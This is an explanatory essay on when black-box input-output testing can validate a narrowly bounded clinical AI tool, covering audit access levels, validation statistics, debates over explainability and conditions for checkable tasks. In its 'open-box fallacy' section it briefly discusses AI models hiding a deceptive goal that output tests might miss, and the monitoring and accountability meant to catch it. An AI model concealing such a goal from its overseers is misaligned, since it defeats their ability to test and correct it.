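# When Black-Box Input-Output Testing Is Enough to Validate a Bounded Clinical AI Tool

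## What black-box testing of a clinical AI tool means

Black-box testing means judging a system only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs, without examining how it produces them. The method is appealing for medical AI because many clinical tools now run on models whose workings no one can follow, but a competent clinician can often check the tools' answers.

Suppose a company offers a hospital a tool for renewing prescriptions. The tool handles only blood-pressure medicines. It reads a patient's record and answers either "renew" or "send to a clinician". It uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. Nobody, including the company's engineers, can say how the weights lead to a particular answer. But physicians can read the same records, decide the right answer for each one and count how often the tool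 agrees. How much evidence of this kind would justify using the tool, and would any amount be enough?

### Levels of access

What a tester can learn depends first on how much access the vendor gives. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. With this access, the hospital could run a thousand old records through the tool, or raise the latest potassium result in a single record and see whether the answer changes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare such testing to crash-testing a car; also having the model's weights would be like being able to inspect every component as well. They list several practical advantages of black-box testing: the vendor reveals no trade secrets, the tester can try situations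 that have not yet arisen, and the same test still works after the vendor changes the model's design, as long as the input and output types stay the same.

Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's internals. For Casper and colleagues, this can mean the activity of some inner parts of the network, or the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Those probabilities would help the hospital distinguish a "renew" at 51% from a "renew" at 99%, which look identical from outside. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and configuration of a running system, without the weights or the training data. Organisations that deploy another company's model, as hospitals usually do, typically have this second kind of access. A hospital therefore has to ask which kind a vendor means by "grey-box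 access".

White-box inspection means examining a model's weights, internal activations (the values the network computes on the way to an answer) or code. White-box access is full access to the trained model, including its gradients, which show how the output would shift if the input or the weights changed slightly. A tester can use gradients to calculate which inputs are likely to make the tool fail, whereas a black-box tester has to search for them by trial and error. A tester with white-box access can also look inside the model for traces of a particular concept, or train it further on new examples to see whether hidden behaviour appears.

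Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents and data, including the training data, design documents, deployment details and the developer's own test results. They also include source code, which Cen and Alur count as part of white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-box, grey-box and white-box access as cumulative, so a white-box tester can do everything a grey-box or black-box tester can. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels, so a hospital might receive extensive documents but no view of the model's internals, or the reverse. Some proposals combine the two kinds of access. The lowest of three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs black-box access with minimal information, and the highest pairs white-box access with comprehensive information.

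Training data and training records can suggest how a tool will behave, but they cannot establish it. If the renewal tool learned from records with few patients over 80, the hospital knows to test harder in that group. It does not know that the tool fails there, because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can produce many different models, depending on the design and settings the developers chose. The training procedure has the same limit, though examining it can expose a bad decision early. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, where around 2017 one formula for ranking posts gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The change amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. Someone who examined the formula earlier might have questioned it. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit because only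 the trained model shows how the finished system behaves, but they agree with Casper and colleagues that such access is not enough for every purpose.

A test is "black-box" when the tester looks only at the tool's inputs and outputs, whatever the model is like inside. The term also describes a kind of model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses it for any predictive model whose calculations are too complicated for a person to understand, and for any model that its owner keeps secret. Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy but doesn't make the calculations less complicated. A tester can run a black-box test even on a scoring rule simple enough to print on a card.

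### Verification and validation

Output tests can serve two easily confused purposes, verification and validation. *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), defines verification as establishing that the makers built a system correctly and to its specified requirements. Validation establishes that the product suits its intended use, meaning the stated purpose, patients, users and setting for which the company offers it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes validation as objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use.

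A tool's specification might require it to send a record to a clinician whenever the last blood-pressure reading is more than twelve months old. If testers submit records with readings eleven and thirteen months old and the tool handles both correctly, they have verified that requirement. But twelve months may be far too long for a patient whose dose recently changed. In that case, the tool meets its specification but is wrong for the job, and further verification will not reveal the problem. To find it, someone has to compare the tool's answers with what the patients needed.

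The FDA took its wording from the US device quality regulation, which has since changed. The revised rule took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). It draws its definitions from that standard and from ISO 9000, as shown in CustomsMobile's copy of the current text, *§ 820.3*. The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to finalise it.

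Computer scientists often use "validation" differently, for the stage of development at which they compare versions of a model and adjust its settings. The FDA asks companies to avoid that usage in their applications. So does the draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators work out common approaches. A "validation accuracy" of 97% in a sales brochure may come from the same records that the developers used to pick the best version, and a model chosen for doing well on those records tends to do less well on others. RAPS separates such tuning data from testing data, an independent set that the training algorithm never uses. The hospital should ask for figures from testing data.

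IMDRF separates validation of the model from clinical evaluation of the device, which covers the whole product, including its users and their workflow. A model that correctly flags doubtful renewals does little good if its warnings go to an inbox nobody reads.

### Internal and external validation

*The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) describes internal validation as a test on the same patient population that developers used to build the model. It can reveal overfitting, which occurs when a model has learned patterns in its training data that won't recur in new data. External validation uses new patients from another place or time, and shows whether the model still performs well on them.

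The simplest method of internal validation is to set aside a random share of the records before training and test on those. In cross-validation, the developers divide the records into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. In bootstrapping, they draw many new samples from the original records, with repeats allowed, train a model on each sample, and measure how much worse it performs on the original records than on its own sample. All three methods use only the development data, so none can show how the tool performs at a hospital with different patients, laboratories or record-keeping. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* describes an intermediate method, internal-external validation, in which developers leave out a whole hospital or region at a time and test on that.

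A model can perform considerably worse on new patients. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review from 2025, compared results inside and outside the development data using the AUROC. This is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on external data, and only a third of the studies had tested externally. Another 2025 review, *Diagnostic Risk Prediction Models for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancers*, found 162 models, of which 91 had internal validation, 33 had external validation and 38 had none.

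"External" refers to the data, so a vendor can carry out an external validation itself. IMDRF's example of external validation is a test on a dataset separate from the training data. A random share of the same hospital's records would fit that description, but Mansmann and Ön would call such a test internal. For the hospital considering the renewal tool, a study from three other hospitals is better evidence than a held-out sample from the vendor's own source, and a trial on the hospital's own recent records would more closely reflect the patients the tool will serve.

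### Sensitivity, specificity and the confidence interval

To score the tool, the hospital needs a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the right answer. Here it might be the agreed judgement of two physicians who read each record without seeing the tool's output. The counts below are invented to illustrate a test on 1,000 renewal requests.

| | Physicians: do not renew without review | Physicians: safe to renew |
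|---|---|---|
| Tool: send to a clinician | 190 | 80 |
| Tool: renew | 10 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of target cases that a test catches. This tool's target cases are requests that need review, and it stopped 190 of 200, a sensitivity of 95%. Specificity is the share of all other cases that the test lets through. The tool let through 720 of 800, a specificity of 90%. The two kinds of error affect patients differently. Ten patients would have received a renewal that the physicians would have held back, and 80 would have waited for a review they did not need.

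The choice of which cases to treat as the ones to catch is a convention. A vendor who defined "safe to renew" as the target would report the same two figures, but swapped. Neither figure gives the share of the tool's renewals that are wrong, which in this table is 10 of 730, or about 1.4%. That share would rise if a larger proportion of requests needed review.

How a tool is tested also depends on the form of its output. IMDRF gives the example of a thermometer, which can give a temperature in degrees, a category such as "normal", or a yes or no for fever. If the renewal tool produced a risk score, someone would have to choose the score above which it refers a patient. A lower cut-off would refer more doubtful requests but also delay more safe ones, so each cut-off would have its own sensitivity and specificity.

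A different 200 doubtful requests would probably have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For 190 out of 200, the standard Wilson method gives an interval from 91.0% to 97.3%. If the test had included only 20 doubtful requests and the tool had caught 19, the sensitivity would still be 95%, but the interval would run from 76.4% to 99.1%. The 800 safe requests do not narrow the interval. The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling, so the true performance could lie well outside it if the physicians misjudged some records or the sample left out patients with kidney disease.

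### Interpretable models, post hoc explanations and explanations of disease

None of these figures explain why the tool gave a particular answer. One way to get such explanations is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. A decision tree for renewals might check the age of the last blood-pressure reading, then the reading itself, then the potassium result, and a pharmacist could trace any patient's path through it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urged developers to build such models for high-stakes uses instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

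A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes the common types. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. SHAP estimates how much each feature of a case contributed to the difference between this prediction and the average one. For one patient, it might attribute most of a "send to a clinician" output to the potassium result. These are local explanations because each is about one output, while global explanations describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Both kinds approximate what the model does. The steps the pharmacist reads in the decision tree are the computation itself, but a SHAP chart is a second model's estimate of the first. That estimate can be wrong even when the model's answer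 is correct, and it can seem plausible when the answer is mistaken. Hatherley and colleagues accept this and argue that such explanations can still help clinicians. They also report their critics' point that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that anyone ought to accept it.

Explaining a disease is different from explaining a model. A physician can know why a patient's blood pressure is high, or how a drug lowers it, without knowing anything about the model. Conversely, a readable decision tree might rely on how many appointments a patient missed last year, which may predict poor outcomes without causing them. The FDA notes that AI models in general rely on correlations that may not correspond to plausible biological mechanisms. IMDRF prefers developers to choose features with scientific support, but its draft allows that further validation on a wide variety of datasets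 may compensate for incomplete evidence. How far validation can replace explanation is still disputed.

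## The argument that validation can replace explanation

Suppose physicians have tested the renewal tool on several thousand records and it did well, but nobody can explain its answers. Some philosophers, physicians and statisticians hold that the hospital can still be justified in using it. Their argument has three premises:

1. What justifies using a tool is evidence that it gives right or beneficial outputs in its intended use.
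2. Testers can get this evidence without knowing the mechanism, meaning how the tool turns an input into an output.
3. The explanations available today add little reliable evidence that a given output is right.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, made the best-known case for putting accuracy ahead of explanation. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, quote London's warning that when the demand for explanations outranks careful testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed". McCoy and colleagues (2022) hold that explainability is valuable only as a means to ends such as trust and control. Doubts about the explanations themselves come from Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, and from Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope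 of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) combines the two lines of thought, arguing that trust should rest on rigorous validation and on studies of how a model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) searched six databases and analysed 34 publications. They found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no drift towards either side over time. London is the figurehead of the camp that says it need not be. Floridi, the figurehead of the opposing camp, would make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

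### Accuracy, benefit and the reasons doctors owe patients

The phrase "right or beneficial" covers two different things, because a tool can be right without benefiting anyone. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a tool's benefit depends on what clinicians do with its outputs. If clinicians distrust an opaque tool and ignore it, a less accurate tool that they understand may help more patients. The paper also cites interviews in which some pathologists said they wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then judge themselves. This is a good objection to relying on accuracy figures alone, but it doesn't show that a tool needs an explanation, since a hospital could directly measure whether patients do better.

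An accuracy figure is also useless to someone who doesn't know what the output means. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. A review of models that predict it found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the developers said they followed the same international guideline, but most interpretations of that guideline left out urine output, the guideline's strongest predictor of how patients will fare. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured weight, an estimate or an ideal weight for the patient's age and sex. A doctor who reads "acute kidney injury likely" can't know what to do about it without knowing which definition the developers used. Pierce and colleagues use the term "semantic transparency" for defining such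 terms clearly, which doesn't require an account of the model's internal calculations.

Holm, in a 2023 paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote, contrasts two views of when a clinician is justified in using an opaque tool's output. On the Validation View, it is enough that the tool has met the standards that medicine sets for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician must also have a post hoc explanation of why the tool produced that output. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient make together, because the doctor has to interpret the evidence, fit it to the patient's circumstances and wishes, and answer for the result. If an accurate but opaque tool recommends removing both of a woman's breasts, knowing that the tool is usually right gives her very little to weigh against the other options. Holm accepts that validation alone may be enough for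 some other decisions.

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, go further and argue that doctors owe patients reasons. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and hopes to live six more months to see her granddaughter's birth. Her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy, but an algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by their quality) recommends palliative care and gives no reason. The doctor follows it because, on average, its recommendations lead to better outcomes than doctors' unaided judgement. But Alice can't tell whether the recommendation suits her. The reason for it may be that chemotherapy would bring suffering she would not accept, or would fail to keep her alive until the birth, or it may be that the algorithm's goal differs from hers. Muralidharan and colleagues compare this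 with a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years and says "trust me". The doctor may be right, and the patient may have good grounds for believing it, but the doctor has still taken the decision away from her.

Accuracy doesn't resolve this objection, and Muralidharan and colleagues themselves argue that explaining the model doesn't either. A chart of the features that pushed the output towards palliative care would not show Alice how that care fits what she wants from her remaining time. She needs someone to connect the options to her priorities.

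Blackman and Veerapen reply that consent has never depended on knowing mechanisms. Doctors already treat conditions with no known cause, and by one estimate up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They also argue that a doctor with other knowledge of the case can use it to assess the tool's recommendation and explain the plan to the patient. A doctor without such knowledge can't judge the tool's explanation either, and has to rely on the tool's test results. This is convincing for the doctor without other knowledge, but it doesn't solve Alice's problem, because her doctor did have other knowledge and set it aside.

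The objection has less force against the renewal tool because the patient has already chosen the medicine and asked for more, and the tool checks only whether continuing is safe. The objection would have much more force if the vendor extended the tool to choosing between drugs. Patients differ in whether they will put up with dizziness to lower their risk of a stroke, so physicians could not specify a single right answer for testers to score against.

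### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London relies on both examples, and McCoy and colleagues add metformin, many antidepressants and gastric bypass surgery. In each case doctors learned that the treatment worked by observing what happened to patients.

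Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths, but the drugs increased deaths. Together these cases support the premise that testers can establish that something works without knowing how, and they show that a plausible mechanism is not enough to establish it.

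Véliz and colleagues (2021), quoted by Pierce and colleagues, object to comparing software with drugs because aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. A hospital can partly answer this objection by insisting on a fixed version. If the vendor doesn't change the weights, code or cut-offs, the tool used in December is the same one that passed the test in June.

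A fixed version of a tool can still face new conditions. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina reached about 90% accuracy on sharp, well-lit images. But in a hospital in Thailand, many photographs were too poorly lit for the system to grade. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a tool was tested on and those it receives in use. Researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice. That assumption is riskier for a model, because its performance can change even between two hospitals in the same city.

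Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that a model with sensible-looking explanations can fail in the same way. They add that a doctor can check whether a patient resembles the people in the training data. That check would help with differences in age or ethnicity but would not reveal dim lighting. Using the system in a real clinic revealed the lighting problem, so the case is a reason for local testing rather than for explanations.

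A stronger objection to the drug comparison is that a doctor prescribing lithium knows the reasons for prescribing it, even if not how it works. If the patient is much older than anyone in the trials, the doctor can decide that the trial results don't apply. A doctor who receives an opaque recommendation doesn't know which facts about the patient led to it. The vendor can list the tool's inputs and describe the test patients, but the doctor still won't know how much weight each fact carried.

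Blackman and Veerapen prefer to compare opaque tools with clinical practice guidelines, where about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. They even call guidelines black boxes. But a doctor can read that a guideline is for patients with condition X and notice that this patient doesn't have it, whereas an opaque tool gives the doctor no such rule to read.

### What critics say about explanations

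Critics of post hoc explanations start with Rudin's argument that if an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler account must therefore be wrong somewhere. Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold" because they make users feel they understand the model when they don't. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a blog commentary on the dispute, notes that the black-box model still makes the decisions, regardless of the explanation.

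Some experiments support the critics. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post hoc explanations, report one in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. In another, explanations that contained no information raised users' trust about as much as genuine ones.

Explanations can still be useful despite Rudin's point. Holm compares them to the ideal gas law, which is not exactly true of any real gas but still helps people understand how gases behave. The practical test of an explanation is whether it helps someone tell a good output, or a good model, from a bad one.

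### A model that seems to get age backwards

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, tested an explanation against a known truth by simulating patients and choosing the causes of kidney disease themselves. Smoking caused high blood pressure, which caused kidney disease. Older age and diabetes also caused kidney disease. Diabetes led doctors to prescribe insulin, which had no effect on the disease. Older age and kidney disease both made people more likely to be in hospital.

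Researchers trained a model to predict kidney disease using 20,000 simulated hospital patients. The model received each patient's age, smoking status, blood-pressure diagnosis and insulin prescriptions, but not whether the patient had diabetes. They then tested it on another 100,000 patients from the same simulation. Its AUROC was 0.80, so it ranked a patient with kidney disease above one without it 80% of the time. It was also well calibrated, so about 30% of the patients to whom it gave a 30% risk, for instance, would have the disease.

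Carriero and colleagues then used SHAP to show how each feature affected the predictions. Insulin had the largest effect even though it did not cause the outcome, while smoking, which was a cause, had the smallest. Older patients also received lower predicted risks, as if age protected the kidneys.

A clinician who saw that chart might well reject the model, even though it had learned a pattern that was true of hospital patients. The invented figures below show how such a pattern can arise.

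| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole population | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With kidney disease | 200 (2%) | 600 (6%) |
| In hospital, with kidney disease | 100 | 300 |
| In hospital, without kidney disease | 98 | 1,880 |
| Share of hospital patients with kidney disease | 51% | 14% |

In the whole population, older people are three times as likely as younger people to have kidney disease. Among hospital patients the pattern reverses, because older people are admitted for many other reasons, while about half of younger patients are admitted for kidney disease. Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when researchers look only at people selected by something (here, being in hospital) that both the feature (older age) and the disease make more likely. A model that predicts which hospital patients have kidney disease is therefore correct when it gives older patients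 a lower risk.

The other two results have similar explanations. Smoking acted only through blood pressure, so once the model had the blood-pressure diagnosis, smoking added little to its predictions. Insulin was useful for prediction because it stood in for the missing diabetes diagnosis, but a doctor who stopped prescribing it to protect patients' kidneys would harm those patients.

The test was also limited because all its patients came from the same simulated hospital population. The AUROC of 0.80 therefore doesn't measure how well the model would perform at a family doctor's surgery, where older people really would be at higher risk. The SHAP chart might lead someone to suspect a problem there, but it can't distinguish a flaw from a genuine feature of hospital patients, whereas a test on the surgery's own records could. Carriero and colleagues designed their simulation to produce these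 reversals, so it shows that they can happen but not how often.

Researchers met a similar pattern in real data when a model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Hospitals had been treating asthmatic patients aggressively, often in intensive care, and that care had kept them alive. London argues that the model was right about the data, which recorded deaths under standard treatment. But a hospital that used its predictions to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that made them true. Here, a pattern that clinicians found odd did lead them to a real danger. An accuracy test against recorded deaths would have missed it, because the records showed how patients fared under standard treatment and the hospital needed to know how they would fare at home.

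*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* warns that people find it hard not to read an explanation as a statement about causes. They may dismiss a sound model because its explanation conflicts with what they know, or trust a poor one because its explanation agrees with that knowledge.

### Evidence that explanations can help

Hatherley and colleagues base their defence on how people perform with explanations. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists using an AI tool to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the tool also showed saliency maps. They were also more likely to follow the tool when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found that explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input.

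Hatherley and colleagues report contrary findings from other studies. In some, people did worse with explanations than without them. In others, explanations increased automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for oneself. They suggest remedies, such as making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the tool's.

The premise that explanations add little is therefore too strong as a general rule. But Senoner and colleagues showed the benefit by scoring the radiologists' answers, which is a kind of output test of the clinician and the tool together. A hospital can treat an explanation as part of the product and measure whether people decide better with it. For the renewal tool, an explanation could help with requests that go to a clinician, but not with renewals that go straight to the pharmacy, because nobody reads it before the patient gets the drug.

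### Rudin's alternative

Rudin would avoid approximate explanations by using interpretable models. London objects that this may reduce accuracy, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless someone shows that it brings patients an offsetting benefit. Rudin denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. For example, COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, did no better than a model with two features. Some opaque models do well only because they have overfitted the benchmark data, and an interpretable model that builds in medical knowledge may perform better in other settings.

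Blackman and Veerapen try to settle the matter mathematically. If *A* is the set of all algorithms that could do a task, and *E* is the subset that people can understand, the best algorithm in *E* can equal the best one in *A* but can't beat it. Requiring an explanation therefore can't improve performance and may reduce it. The reasoning is sound, but it compares the best algorithms that could exist, and developers never find those. They have limited data and time, and a restriction that rules out bad models can lead them to a better one. If two vendors offer renewal tools, one opaque and one readable, the hospital should test both on the same records. If the results are about the same, it has good reason to choose the readable one, because a pharmacist can check its steps as well as its answers.

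Carriero and colleagues stress that their conclusion also applies to transparent models. A simple formula fitted to the same hospital patients could have given age a protective effect too, which would have been visible in the formula.

### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is a philosophical account of what, other than an explanation, might justify relying on a tool. According to Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output when they have grounds to think the algorithm is reliable. The algorithm may make occasional mistakes, provided that it consistently produces scientifically valid outputs overall. Most people rely on weather forecasts in this way, without knowing any meteorology.

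Durán and colleagues, who write about forensic evidence, sort the grounds for reliability into three types. Technical grounds include good design and validation results. Scientific grounds include established knowledge that the inputs bear on the question. Societal grounds include acceptance by the relevant experts and use by trained people. For the renewal tool, these might be its test results, the known link between certain blood-pressure drugs and potassium levels, and agreement among physicians and pharmacists that the tool is fit to use.

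Durán and colleagues argue that accuracy is not enough, using the example of a 2016 study in which Wu and Zhang claimed to identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Wu and Zhang could have explained the classifications by pointing to the curve of a nose or the distance between the eyes. But no scientific theory connects such features to crime, so Durán and colleagues reject the claim despite its reported accuracy and the available explanation.

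Another possible diagnosis is that the classifier used a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in general. Durán and colleagues mention a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources, the classifier could have done well by recognising the source, and the fault would then be in the test. Scientific knowledge would still have helped the testers see that 95% was suspiciously high and that they should look for a shortcut.

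Durán and colleagues allow strong grounds of one type to make up for missing grounds of another, but they do not specify how much of one can replace the other. This is a weakness when the strong grounds are expert agreement, because experts can agree and be wrong, as surgeons were about radical mastectomy. When testers can check the answers, as they can for prescription renewals, test results should count for more than expert acceptance.

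Theunissen and Browning consider this framework essential but too focused on the laboratory. They would add an "institutional explanation", which describes how the developers built the tool, whom they consulted, what they did to make it work in real clinics and who will keep checking it. A doctor could use this explanation to judge whether the eye-disease system was ready for a dimly lit room, without learning anything about the system's weights.

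### Tools that act without a clinician

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments so far do not establish that explanation is necessary when a clinician makes the decision. The clinician can weigh the output alongside the examination, the history and the patient's wishes, and can then justify the whole decision. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling on the grounds of European fundamental-rights law and procedural fairness, which requires that patients can understand and challenge decisions about their care. They criticize many authors for treating every use of an opaque tool as automated decision-making.

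When the renewal tool answers "send to a clinician", a person makes the decision, but when it answers "renew" and the pharmacy fills the prescription, no person does. Better test results would not fully answer Blackman and Veerapen's concern, which is about whether a patient can contest a decision, not how often the decision is right. A patient whose request goes to a clinician can at least argue with the clinician, but one who receives an unsafe renewal got what they asked for and has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. The hospital could partly address this by telling patients that software approved the renewal and letting them ask for a review, but most would have no reason to ask.

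The distinction between advisory and autonomous tools matters only if the clinician actually weighs each recommendation. A physician who approves two hundred recommendations an hour is not doing so, and the tool is then close to autonomous even if the procedure requires the physician's approval.

### The open-box fallacy

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from clinical tools to AI in general. They accept that knowledge of a model's mechanism can be valuable evidence, but consider it a fallacy to make such knowledge the deciding condition for using the model. They argue that this knowledge is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient because a perfectly transparent tool may still have no one monitoring it or responsible for it.

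Konrad and colleagues compare AI with surgeons. A hospital judges a surgeon by training, examinations and results, without needing a theory of how the surgeon's brain reaches decisions, and a regulator can withdraw the surgeon's licence. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a surgeon who passes an examination can usually handle similar cases, while AI models can fail at a task that looks almost the same as one they do well. Konrad and colleagues make this unevenness part of their argument. They cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on one task beyond its abilities. They conclude that permission should cover one specific use and not a model in general, so a tool with good results on blood-pressure renewals would not be permitted to handle diabetes drugs on the strength of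 those results.

They also consider the objection that only inspecting a model's internals could expose a hidden, deceptive goal. They grant that inspection may provide the most direct evidence of such a goal, and that it is necessary where nothing else is reliable, but they deny that every use of AI requires it. They hold that output tests are not enough by themselves and that a deployment must also have a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, an accountable party, a way for people to contest decisions and a procedure for withdrawing it. Unlike Durán and colleagues, they do not let strength in one of these areas make up for the absence of another.

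The lack of an explanation is therefore not in itself a reason to reject a tool if its validation is adequate for the intended use and a clinician makes the final decision. If the tool acts alone, the hospital must also give patients a way to contest what it does. A particular validation may still be inadequate. The eye-disease system's good accuracy figure came from photographs unlike those in the clinic, and the pneumonia model predicted an outcome that depended on the treatment it might have led doctors to withhold. A hospital that gives up explanations must be able to rule out such errors by testing, which is possible only if the task has answers that someone can check.

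## What makes a clinical task bounded and its answers checkable

A bounded task has specified inputs, a limited set of possible outputs and a right answer that someone can establish. Before a hospital relies on output tests, it also needs to know what happens to requests outside the tool's intended use, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. This gives five conditions:

1. The vendor specifies the inputs.
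2. The outputs are few or follow a fixed form.
3. Someone can establish the right answer for each input.
4. The system recognises and refuses inputs outside its scope.
5. The hospital knows the cost of each kind of error.

### What a test loses when a condition fails

Testers can only sample from inputs they can describe. The renewal tool's input might be a record with fixed fields: the drug, the dose, the patient's age, and dated blood-pressure readings and laboratory results. A tester can check each field and notice that the sample contains nobody over 90, or no records with a missing potassium result. If the input is whatever a patient types, there are no fields to check, and a score of 95% applies only to the kinds of message the testers thought of.

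Fixed outputs such as "renew" and "send to a clinician" are easy to count. A dose can take many values, but it has a fixed form (a number, a unit and a frequency), so a program can compare it with the right answer. Free text is harder to check because two good answers rarely match word for word, so somebody has to read each one. It can also contain mistakes that nobody planned to look for. For example, a test that counts only referrals would record a success if a tool correctly referred a patient to a clinician but also told her to double her dose while she waited.

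If nobody can establish the right answer, testers can't measure how often the tool is right, though they can still measure whether it gives the same output twice or whether clinicians like what it produces.

A scope check is a rule or model that refuses or refers inputs outside the intended use. Without one, the tool also answers kinds of requests that testers never scored. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are out of scope and the tool gets half of them wrong. If it is 95% accurate on the other 900, it makes 45 mistakes on in-scope requests and 50 on out-of-scope ones, but a test limited to in-scope records would still show 95% accuracy.

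Some scope checks are simple, such as a rule that rejects any drug not on a list of blood-pressure medicines. Recognising a record that contains another patient's laboratory results is much harder. The hospital should test the check with requests both inside and outside the scope, because a check that refuses everything is safe but useless. Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring the share of a deployed tool's logged queries that fall inside its declared scope. If that share is low, the test results describe only a small part of what the tool does.

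The last condition is that someone has decided how serious each kind of error is relative to the others. The renewal tool in the earlier example made 10 unsafe renewals and 80 unnecessary referrals in 1,000 requests, so it was 91% accurate. A tool that made 80 unsafe renewals and 10 unnecessary referrals would also be 91% accurate. Testing can count both kinds of error, but the hospital has no basis for setting a pass mark until someone decides how many delayed renewals are acceptable to prevent one unsafe renewal.

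### Four clinical tasks compared

| | Heart rhythm from an ECG | Drug dose from a note | Summary of a consultation | Advice to any patient on any symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified inputs | Yes | Yes, if the vendor lists the types of note | Mostly | No |
| Few or fixed outputs | Yes | Yes | Only the headings | No |
| Right answer | Usually, from an expert panel | Usually, from the text | For each statement, but not for the whole | Often not, from the message alone |
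| Scope check | Partial | Possible | Possible | Nothing to refuse |
| Known cost of errors | Largely | Largely, for each drug | Varies from sentence to sentence | No |

Classifying a heart rhythm from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, comes closest to meeting all five conditions. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol for a screening trial, describes an algorithm that can report 13 abnormal rhythms, a normal rhythm or "noise". The trial counts a recording as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, only if at least 30 continuous seconds fit the pattern, so two readers of the same recording are at least answering the same question. The "noise" output is a partial scope check because it covers unreadable recordings but not readable ones from kinds of patients the developers never tested.

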